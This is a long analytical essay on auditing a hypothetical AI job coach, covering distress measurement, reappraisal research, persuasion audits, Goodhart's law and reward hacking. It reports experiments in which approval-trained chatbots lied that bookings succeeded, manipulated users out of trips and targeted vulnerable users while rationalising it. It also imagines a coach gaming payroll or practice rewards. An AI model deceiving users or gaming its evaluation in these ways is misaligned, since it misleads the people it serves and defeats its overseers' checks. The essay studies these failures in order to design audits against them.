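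People may get help elsewhere. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. If many people in the hard arm have another chatbot write their applications, the two arms will differ less than the company thinks, and useful difficulty may look useless. The company should privately ask people in both arms about outside help and promise that the answers won't affect anyone's place.

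The company should also compare how much time people spend on each version. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who wrote code without AI could accurately recall a line of it straight afterwards, against 48% of those with AI. But the students without AI also worked longer, for an average of 24 minutes against 16, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time. If Ruth spends twice as many hours on the hard version, the company should find out what she would have learned by spending those hours on something less unpleasant.

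### What the extra distress achieved

Suppose an independent researcher texts all 1,000 participants every evening during the twelve weeks and asks them to rate their distress from 0 to 10. A rating of 7 or more counts as a day of marked distress. People who quit keep getting the texts. The hard arm averages 30 such days per person and the light arm 15. Across the 500 people in the hard arm, the extra difficulty added

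(30 − 15) × 500 = 7,500 days of marked distress

In the employment result, the hard arm was 1 percentage point behind, which is five fewer people in work. Taken at face value, the 7,500 days achieved nothing. The most favourable reading uses the top of the 95% interval, where the hard version puts 5.2 percentage points more people in work:

0.052 × 500 ≈ 26 people

7,500 / 26 ≈ 290 days of marked distress for each extra person in work

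At the bottom of the interval, about 7.2 points the other way, the company would have caused the distress and also left 36 fewer people in work. It should not publish 290 days as its estimate of the harm, since that figure is close to the lowest the employment data allow.

The 290 bad days for each extra job don't all fall on the person who gets it. If they did, she might reasonably accept them, since a job can last for years and being out of work is distressing too. People in the hard arm have 15 more bad days on average, and even on the favourable reading the net gain is 26 jobs among 500 people. For Ruth, deciding before the programme starts, the best case is 15 more days of marked distress in return for a chance of being in work a year later that is about 5 percentage points higher.

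The company could improve the calculation by continuing the evening texts through the end of the year, perhaps for one week in each month. If the hard version helped people find work sooner, they might have fewer bad days in the autumn, which would bring the total difference below 7,500, but the difference would be larger if the hard version left them exhausted. The distress ratings are self-reports, though, so the coach could still lower the count by persuading people to give lower ratings.

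## Checking whether a system talks people into seeing pain as growth

The coach can wait until week 12 and persuade people that their distress was good for them, rather than persuading them every evening to give lower distress ratings. For some people that will be true, and hearing it may help. An audit has to distinguish helping people make sense of a hard time from merely persuading them to see it more favorably.

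### When a new interpretation helps

Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation, usually to feel better about it. It is a standard method in therapy and often works. In a review of the research, Ford and Troy (2019) report that people on average feel better after reappraising, and that people who do it habitually tend to have better psychological health. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a study of 21,644 people in several countries, in which a short online lesson in reappraisal reduced negative emotions about the COVID-19 pandemic and increased positive ones.

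Ruth could use this kind of help. If she concludes from thirty rejections that she is unemployable, the coach might point out that each post had about 200 applicants, so one rejection is weak evidence about her. This is accurate and makes it easier for her to keep looking.

But people often can't make reappraisal work. Ford and Troy cite laboratory experiments in which a third to a half of participants felt worse after trying it than when they reacted naturally. Even successful reappraisal can leave people worse off, because unpleasant emotions have uses. People who reasoned away their anger in an economic game accepted more unfair offers, and people who reasoned away their fear in another game took bigger risks. Reappraisal was also associated with worse psychological health when people faced stress they could have done something about.

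The evidence that reappraisal weakens the motive to act is mixed. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*. In all six samples, people who reappraised more took or planned less political action, such as protesting or donating money. In the last two samples, the researchers also told a randomly chosen group to view upsetting news about Donald Trump in a less negative light. That group felt less negative emotion than the others, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but planned just as much political action.

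Ford and colleagues suggest that some people resented the instruction and asserted themselves by planning to act. It could also be that people who reappraise on their own care less about politics to begin with. *The Hidden Cost of Control*, a study of students whose parents had divorced, even reports that reappraisal promoted action but also preserved distress.

Reinterpreting pain is most dangerous when it keeps someone where they can be harmed again. *Cognitive Reframing of Intimate Partner Aggression* (2018) draws on interviews with 27 women at a domestic violence shelter, five of whom partly blamed themselves. One woman, who went to hospital after her partner kicked her in the stomach, explained the attack by saying she had not cleaned the house the right way. Such explanations can help someone cope while she cannot leave, but they also give her reasons to stay.

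People may also misjudge how they would feel after leaving. Purdue University (2013) describes a study of 171 young people whose partners were verbally, psychologically or physically aggressive. About three months later, 46 of them were no longer in a relationship, and on average they were happier than they had predicted. Those who expected a breakup to make them unhappy were more likely to stay. An AI counsellor that told such a person her relationship was teaching her patience would give her another reason to stay.

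A job programme is much less dangerous, but Ruth can also leave it or move to the lighter version. The coach chose her workload, she can refuse it, and the company looks better if she doesn't. This differs from the position of a therapist who helps a widow find meaning in her loss, because the therapist did not cause the death and the widow can't undo it. The coach may do Ruth good by helping her bear employers' silence, but if it helps her bear 40 applications a week when she agreed to 25, the company is the main beneficiary.

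### Remembered pain and felt pain

A coach can change how people remember a hardship by changing how it ends, without saying anything about it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or a slightly longer one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This hurt less than what came before. Doctors learned which version to use only at the final stage, and nobody told the patients. Patients rated their pain every 60 seconds, then rated their total discomfort once the sedatives had worn off.

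| | Ordinary procedure | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The extra time did not reduce the earlier pain, yet patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain but at only 0.10 with how long the procedure lasted.

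Redelmeier and colleagues tried this because colonoscopy can detect cancer early, and people with better memories of it might be more willing to have another. Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had the longer version came back, compared with 48% of the others. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, their reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found.

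The same effect could hide a coach's harshness. Suppose one version of the programme lasts ten weeks, with average distress of 6 out of 10. Another version has the same ten weeks followed by two easier ones at 2 out of 10. People in the longer version go through more distress in total, with weekly ratings that add up to 64 instead of 60. But their average is 5.3 instead of 6 and their last weeks are mild, so they may remember the programme as less unpleasant. If the company trains the coach on answers from the final week, it could learn to be gentle at the end without becoming any less harsh before that.

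Nobody has shown that a result from a half-hour procedure carries over to twelve weeks, and the effect was only half a point. A gentle ending is also kind in itself. The company would be making a mistake only if it took people's milder memories as evidence that the earlier weeks had been mild.

### What models learn from users' approval

In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to change what users wanted instead of telling them it had failed. It was supposed to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that the simulated users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped learning to lie about bookings and learned to talk users out of the trip, which left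 them with nothing to complain about. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the therapy-like experiments, the model singled out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An auditor who asks the coach why it called Ruth's rejections valuable may therefore get a caring explanation whether or not the claim is true. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

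These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to distort what the user believes, values or does. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Potential for distortion was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind.

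Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For every kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got an above-average share of thumbs-up. That share was well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had actually judged or acted against their own values. Those signs often included regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

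But approval stayed above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Most of these users in the main sample kept believing it and expressed no regret. A job coach that gave Ruth a false account of her hardship would probably get the same result, because she can't regret being misled until she finds out.

The study has several limits. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation on its own, so they missed any regret that users expressed elsewhere. Their classifiers make mistakes, and a conversation that could have distorted someone's beliefs may not have done so. The study covers a single company's product and did not look specifically at hardship.

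Developers don't have to train on raw approval either. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that rewards helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts written to invite replies that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed how often the chosen reply did this. But the job programme's company trains on the raw share of yes answers, which has no such safeguard.

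### Running the audit

An audit of the coach's influence on people's judgment could follow these steps:

1. An outsider records people's distress as it happens and keeps the ratings where the coach can't see or change them.
2. Someone other than the coach asks whether the hardship was worth it, in the same words for everyone, and promises that the coach will not see the answer.
3. A lottery decides whether each person answers before or after the coach's closing conversation, in which it explains which setbacks did her good.
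4. Outside reviewers read a sample of the conversations.
5. The company reports the results for vulnerable people separately.

The evening texts from the difficulty audit already cover the first step, and they also allow a comparison of felt and remembered distress. Suppose people in the hard arm recorded an average of 30 days of marked distress but recall 18 in week 12, while people in the light arm recorded 15 and recall 14. Those in the hard arm remember far less distress than they recorded, and somebody should find out whether the coach or an easy final two weeks caused the difference. Ratings made at the time can also be wrong. In the study that Purdue University describes, people with aggressive partners misread how bad they felt while they were still together.

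The simplest way to run the lottery is to ask everyone the question at noon on the same day. Half of them have the closing conversation that morning, and the other half have it that afternoon. Both groups will then have had the same amount of time to think about the programme. Each person should answer only once, since someone who said no in the morning might repeat it later just to be consistent.

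Reviewers should check the conversations for signs that the coach played down something that Ruth said was hurting her, told her that no easier route existed, blamed her for a problem that it caused, discouraged her from leaving, or credited a setback with a gain that nobody had measured. Besides a random sample, they should read the conversations of people who recorded a lot of distress but strongly approved of it at the end. Some of these people will have good reasons, but a coach that explains away harm would produce the same pattern.

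AI classifiers can help choose which conversations people read. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, more than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rating that is one level off can still confuse mild with moderate. A cheaper classifier that screened conversations first missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant ones. The reviewers should therefore also read some conversations that the software has passed as harmless.

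Results for vulnerable people should be reported separately because there may be too few of them to noticeably change the overall approval rate. If the coach misled ten people in the hard arm into approving, the rate would rise by at most 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for distortion was more common among users who showed more signs of vulnerability. Before the programme starts, an outsider should decide who counts as vulnerable, for example people with a recent bereavement or nobody to confide in. The outsider should not tell the coach, though it may still work out who they are from what they write. A percentage is of little use for so few people, so reviewers should ask permission to read all of their conversations.

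### What the before-and-after trial shows

Suppose that all 500 people in the hard arm reach week 12 and the lottery divides them into two groups of 250. Of those who answer before the closing conversation, 180 (72%) say that the hardship was worth it. Of those who answer after it, 220 (88%) say so. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 250 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 250) ≈ 0.035

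The 95% interval therefore runs from about 9 to 23 points. Who talked to the coach first was random, so the gap estimates how the conversation changed people's answers. If the company asked everyone afterward, it would report 88% and not know that a single conversation had produced about 16 points of that figure.

This doesn't show that the extra approval is false. The coach may have played Ruth her practice interviews from weeks 1 and 12, and she may have heard an improvement she hadn't noticed. The Harvard physics students who learned more from classes they found frustrating would also have judged those classes better with more information. People can change their minds because they learned something, because somebody flattered them, or because a friendly goodbye put them in a good mood.

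Comparing the answers with an independent measurement can help separate these explanations. Suppose examiners score everyone's unaided interview shortly before the closing conversation and find that 150 people in each group have improved since the start.

| Said the hardship was worth it | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| People who had improved | 120 of 150 (80%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
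| People who had not improved | 60 of 100 (60%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 250 (72%) | 220 of 250 (88%) |

Here approval rises by 10 points among people who had improved and by 25 among the others. If the coach were mainly giving people accurate news about their progress, approval should rise most among those who had improved. Before the conversation, approval was 20 points higher among people who had improved, so it was some indication of who had improved. Afterward the difference was only 5 points.

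That would be a reason to suspect the coach, though not proof. The difference between the two rises is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29, so it could be small. Some people whose interviewing hadn't improved may have gained in another way that the coach helped them see.

The company could test the explanation more directly by replacing the closing conversation, for a third group, with a short summary written by an outsider. The summary would list each person's interview scores and recorded distress, along with the light arm's results so far. If approval in that group also reached 88%, the facts alone would be enough to explain the rise. If it stayed near 72%, the coach's framing would be the more likely cause.

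Running the same trial in the light arm would help too. Suppose the closing conversation also raises approval there by 16 points, because the coach tells people that a moderate pace was just what they needed. Then the conversation can get people to approve of whatever difficulty they had, so their approval can't be used to judge how much they should have had.

Even if the gap is zero, the coach may have persuaded people by week 8 of the twelve weeks it spent talking to them. The 72% who approve before the closing conversation may include many such people. To measure that influence, the company would need another lottery at the start. Half of each arm would get a coach that sets the same tasks and gives the same feedback but never comments on what a setback means. If those people improve as much as the others but approve much less, the coach's interpretations are raising approval without improving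 skill.

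## What happens to a check once the system is rewarded for passing it

Suppose the company now has payroll records, blinded examiners' interview scores, and distress ratings that the coach can't edit. Somebody will eventually suggest training the coach on them, since they are much better evidence of growth than a yes in week 12. Anderson and colleagues would allow this for follow-up measures that researchers have validated. But researchers normally validate a measure while nobody is trying to raise it, so validation can't show that the measure will still track the goal once the coach is rewarded for raising it.

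### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise and affects every imperfect measure. If the company tries many versions of the coach and keeps the one with the highest employment rate, that version will probably be good but also lucky, perhaps because a warehouse opened near many of its participants.

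Extremal failure happens when a company pushes a measure beyond the range anyone has studied. Suppose people who send 20 job applications a week interview better a year later than people who send 10. If a coach therefore demands 80, people will become exhausted and paste the same letter into every form.

In causal failure, a measure normally follows the goal, but someone raises it in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People who have grown through a setback can often explain what they learned, so the company might count such explanations. If it adds a lesson that requires everyone to write one, the count goes up even if nobody has grown.

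Adversarial failure requires a second party with a different aim. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A coach rewarded for each person on a payroll at day 365 could steer people like Ruth into temporary jobs that end on day 366.

This can happen without training in the usual sense. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize a language model: changing its internal weights, picking the best of several outputs, and revising its standing instructions. All three can exploit a scoring mistake. A company is still optimizing for payroll records if it rewrites the coach's instructions whenever employment results are disappointing, even if it never trains on those records.

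### Picking the best of a hundred versions

Noise is the easiest of these failures to calculate. Suppose the company tests 100 versions of the coach. Each has a true benefit B, and the check adds an error E, so the score is S = B + E. B and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so an average version has a benefit of 0.

The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. For the winning version, that gives

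average score = 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

average true benefit = 3.5 × 1 / (1 + 1) ≈ 1.8

The second line halves the score because benefit and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of a high score on average. With a perfect check, the selected version would have had a benefit of about 2.5.

| How the company chooses | Winner's score | Winner's true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10, one check | 2.2 | 1.1 |
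| Best of 100, one check | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Best of 10,000, one check | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Best of 100, average of two checks with independent errors | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Best of 100, average of two checks with the same errors | 3.5 | 1.8 |

As the company searches through more candidates, the highest score becomes more misleading, but the candidate that earns it keeps getting better. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in a case like this. The company can therefore use the score to choose, though it would be a mistake to take the score at face value.

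A second check helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first check's. If the errors correlate at 0.4, about what Hossain and colleagues found between leading AI models from different companies, the true benefit is 1.9 instead of 2.0. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces gaming but doesn't end it, because the models share systematic errors.

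The calculation also assumes the company measures every version equally well. Arbital gives an example with five options worth $10 each and five that lose $20 each. Estimates for the good options are typically off by $2, and those for the bad ones by $100. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will probably get a bad one. The company would make the same mistake if it compared versions tried on 20 people with versions tried on 500, because small groups more often produce extreme results.

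Suppose an outsider also measures the winner with a held-out check whose errors are unrelated to the first check's. Luck on the first check doesn't affect the held-out result, which averages 1.8, the true value. A single reading can still be off by a point or more in either direction.

The company may also want to use the held-out check to choose a version. Suppose it runs the search ten times, gets ten winners, each the best of its own hundred, and picks the one with the highest held-out score. The true benefit of that version is about 2.5, up from 1.8. But its held-out score is about 3.7, so this score is now too high as well. To find out how good the new version is, the company needs a third check.

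### Very large errors, and errors the coach can influence

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one of the 100 versions uses a trick that adds 10 points to its score without helping anyone. That version will almost always win, and its true benefit is 0 on average, so the company might as well have picked at random. Testing only ten of the hundred, chosen at random, would have given people a better coach. The test would have included the trick version one time in ten, and the winner's true benefit would have averaged about 1.0.

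A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the measure's error largely determines what happens under strong optimization. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further is useless, and strong when it is harmful.

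In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the true goal. If benefit and error are both normally distributed, the benefit keeps rising as selection gets harder, even when the two are related, provided that the benefit varies more than the error. In one of their heavy-tailed examples, though, large errors are most likely where the benefit is small, and hard selection drives the benefit towards zero. A coach that explains hardship could easily produce that pattern, because the people who gained least are the ones whose answers it has the most room to improve by talking.

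Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimization, because nobody can predict where optimization will start to fail without measuring the true goal. This seems too pessimistic for a job coach. The company can't predict when its training measure will fail, but a held-out check could reveal the failure soon afterwards, and the company could return to an earlier version. This helps less if the failure harms people before the check's results arrive, and payroll records take a year.

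These calculations treat each version's error as fixed, but the job coach can increase the error in its own favour by talking to people. Keeping a check out of training is therefore not enough if the same persuasion can raise both the check and the training measure. Suppose the company trains on its week-12 question and keeps a second satisfaction survey that it never trains on. If the coach has persuaded people that their rejections were good for them, they will say so in both. In the example with 100 versions, a held-out check that shares all its errors with the training measure would give 3.5, not 1.8.

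For the same reason, the company can't rely on keeping some people out of training instead of some measures. Testing the coach on those people, as developers commonly do with held-out examples, would show whether it merely got lucky with the first group. But a coach that steers everyone into temporary jobs will do so with the test group too.

### Rewarding only part of what matters

Economists studied a similar problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

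With one measured task and one unmeasured task, and leaving out a term for risk, the best reward for the measured task is

reward = b₁ − k × b₂

Here b₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, b₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. Suppose the measured task is interview practice, the unmeasured task is helping people keep up with their friends, and an hour of each is worth 1. If every hour of practice displaces an hour with friends, k is 1 and the best reward is zero. If it displaces a quarter of an hour, k is 0.25 and the best reward is 0.75. If practice makes people more sociable, so that each hour of it adds half an hour with friends, k is −0.5 and the best reward is 1.5.

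A fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one task well. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely pay a bonus for finishing on time. The owner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to specify in a contract, and a bonus would draw effort away from both. Examiners in the job programme are paid a fixed fee for a similar reason.

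A fixed wage works in this model because people do some work willingly without a bonus. Whether an AI coach does anything useful without a reward depends on its earlier training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only for the first. This result transfers well to AI coaching. The company could train one system on interview drills and leave deciding how much hardship to impose to a separate system that gets no reward for the scores.

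Wang and Huang (2026) apply the theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that if a system has limited effort and an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, the system will tend to put too little effort into the others. The shortfall depends on λ, the share of the system's behaviour that follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims.

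In an invented case, the coach has ten hours a week to divide between interview practice and friendships. The two are equally valuable, and the result in each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the ideal is five hours each. The company rewards practice at its true value and doesn't measure friendships. If λ is 0.5, the coach spends eight hours on practice and two on friendships. The result for friendships is 37% below the ideal, but the total is only 5% below, so somebody looking only at the total might not notice. If λ is 0.9, friendships get about six minutes and the total is 23% below the ideal.

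Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and evaluation budgets seldom grow as fast as the number of pairs. They conjecture that a capable enough system would go from gaming its evaluation to damaging it, but they analyze that step only partially. Their main proof compares the system with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that a coach trained on a partial measure is worse than an untrained coach.

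Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a system that keeps optimizing an incomplete measure can eventually leave people worse off than when it started. The proof requires that improving one thing eventually comes at the expense of others, and that something outside the measure can fall far enough to cause this harm.

Their example is a website that recommends content, but it adapts easily to the job programme. Suppose interviewing, pay, friendships and health each have a score, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100, because people have limited time and energy. The overall benefit is the sum of the scores. People start at 1 each for interviewing and pay and 7 each for friendships and health, a total of 16. The company rewards interviewing and pay. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. After that,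 friendships and health fall by more than interviewing and pay rise. If the coach continues until friendships and health are at 0, interviewing and pay are at about 7.1 each and the total is about 14. A company that checked all four scores halfway through would have had good reason to continue.

A system rewarded for hardship itself could also learn to prolong it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time in a state that earns no reward. It also earns a twentieth of the large reward for each step it stays at an intermediate goal. Staying there earns more per step on average, so the system never reaches the final goal. Similarly, an AI coach that got a little credit for each exercise a person completed, and a lot for each job they got, could learn to keep people practising.

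### How Texas school scores responded to rewards

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the scores also affected evaluations of teachers and principals, and in some cases their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these scores with scores on a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. Classroom teachers gave the state test to their own students, while an outside body selected the schools for the national test and trained administrators gave it.

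Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, close to the nationwide gains. The gap between white and Black students grew slightly on the national test but shrank on the state test, until it was about half the size of the national-test gap.

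Klein and colleagues don't know why the results differed, but they consider narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. Texas published the questions every year and then wrote new ones in much the same style, so schools could practise for them. Teachers in low-scoring schools reported more test preparation, which could have made the gap between groups appear to shrink.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores should rise faster on a test that matches what the state's schools teach. That is a fair point, and it means the difference between the tests is not all inflation. A school that taught more of the Texas curriculum would have achieved something, even if the national test didn't measure it. *RAND versus RAND* also points out that another team at RAND, the research organization that published Klein's paper, had found strong gains in Texas on the national test after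 adjusting for students' backgrounds.

Some of the improvement appears on both tests. Fourth-grade maths scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test, clearly faster than in the rest of the country, though gains on the state test were again larger. The rewards may therefore have improved teaching, at least in maths, while making the state test a poor measure of that improvement. Klein and colleagues recommend regularly auditing state test scores against an outside test. Their findings also support giving people in the job programme an unfamiliar kind of task, not just new questions.

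### How recommender systems replaced clicks

Early recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see, optimized for clicks, views and likes. According to Denton and colleagues, platforms then realized that these signals often conflict with what people want in the longer run, and began optimizing for "long-term value". But they mostly measured that value as retention or continued engagement. Denton and colleagues argue that this often fails to reduce addiction, echo chambers and damage to relationships, and can make them worse.

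The platforms corrected the time horizon but still chose a measure, retention, that their product could raise without helping anyone. This account is a historical summary, not an experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the Texas scores. People may also keep using a service because it is good. But retention would be an especially bad measure for a job coach, because a person who finds work and feels confident has little reason to come back. If the company trained the coach to keep people subscribed for a year, it would reward the coach for leaving Ruth unsure of herself.

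### Training on a check or holding it out

The company will train the coach on something, so there is a case for training it on good checks. If the company reserves payroll records and interviews for evaluation, it may keep training with the week-12 question, which is worse. A check also helps Ruth only if someone acts on it, and Denton and colleagues complain that long-term evidence rarely affects how developers build their models. They want methods that turn this evidence into training objectives.

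The case against rewarding the coach for the real outcome is partly practical, because a result that arrives a year later is hard to attribute to particular replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome and rewarding the coach according to that prediction. The coach would then be optimizing the prediction, not the payroll record, and the second model bases the prediction on a conversation the coach helped write. Training on simulated outcomes, as in hindsight simulation, also replaces the real result with a model's guess.

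The company could train on short practice tasks and a few follow-up questions, and hold out the year-end payroll records, the blinded interviews and friends' reports. If the training measures rise while the held-out ones stay flat, as happened to some extent in Texas, it should stop training and find out why. It could later train on one of the held-out checks, but only after an outsider has replaced it with a new one. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what they optimize each mode for, which would also let outsiders see which checks are still held out.

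A company can make a held-out check less reliable without training on it, by submitting one version after another. This carries the same risk of false positives as testing many outcomes. If each useless version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the first 14 will pass. The outside body should set a limit on attempts in advance and publish how many the company used. It could also report only whether each version passed, so that the company learns less about how to pass next time, but this would make it harder to fix a coach that failed.

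Changing the measures is another way to keep them useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can stay beneficial if people keep re-targeting its measure at whatever matters most at the time, and do so often relative to how fast the system changes things. Their result also assumes that the system doesn't waste resources. The outside body could draw some of next year's measures at random from a list after the company has finalized the coach, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. Changing measures makes years hard to compare, but the lottery between the hard and light arms still allows a fair comparison within each year. If the company trains on the results each time, though, the coach will gradually adapt to everything on the list.

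Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so all these checks need data from ordinary use.

Some rules work better as hard limits than as scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often restrict what workers may do when they can't measure the work well. Two of the consent rules are already hard limits. The coach may not exceed the 25 applications a week that Ruth agreed to, and it may not contact her while she decides whether to enrol. The coach gets no extra reward for staying further below a limit, so the limit doesn't encourage it to exaggerate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several papers on the related idea of limiting how strongly a system optimizes.

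In the example with four scores, a limit on how far friendships and health could fall would have prevented most of the damage. If the company didn't let them fall at all, they would stay at 7 and the total at 16, because nothing else would have room to improve. If it let them fall to 5, the coach would stop at the best possible total of 20. The company can't know in advance that 5 is the right number, but a limit of 4 or 6 would still give a total above 19.

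Enforcing such a limit still requires someone to measure friendships and health, and the coach could try to influence that measurement too. It can also shift hardship to areas without limits. If the company caps applications but not criticism, for example, the coach may become harsher in practice interviews. Auditors who read the conversations should look for new kinds of hardship as well as breaches of existing limits.
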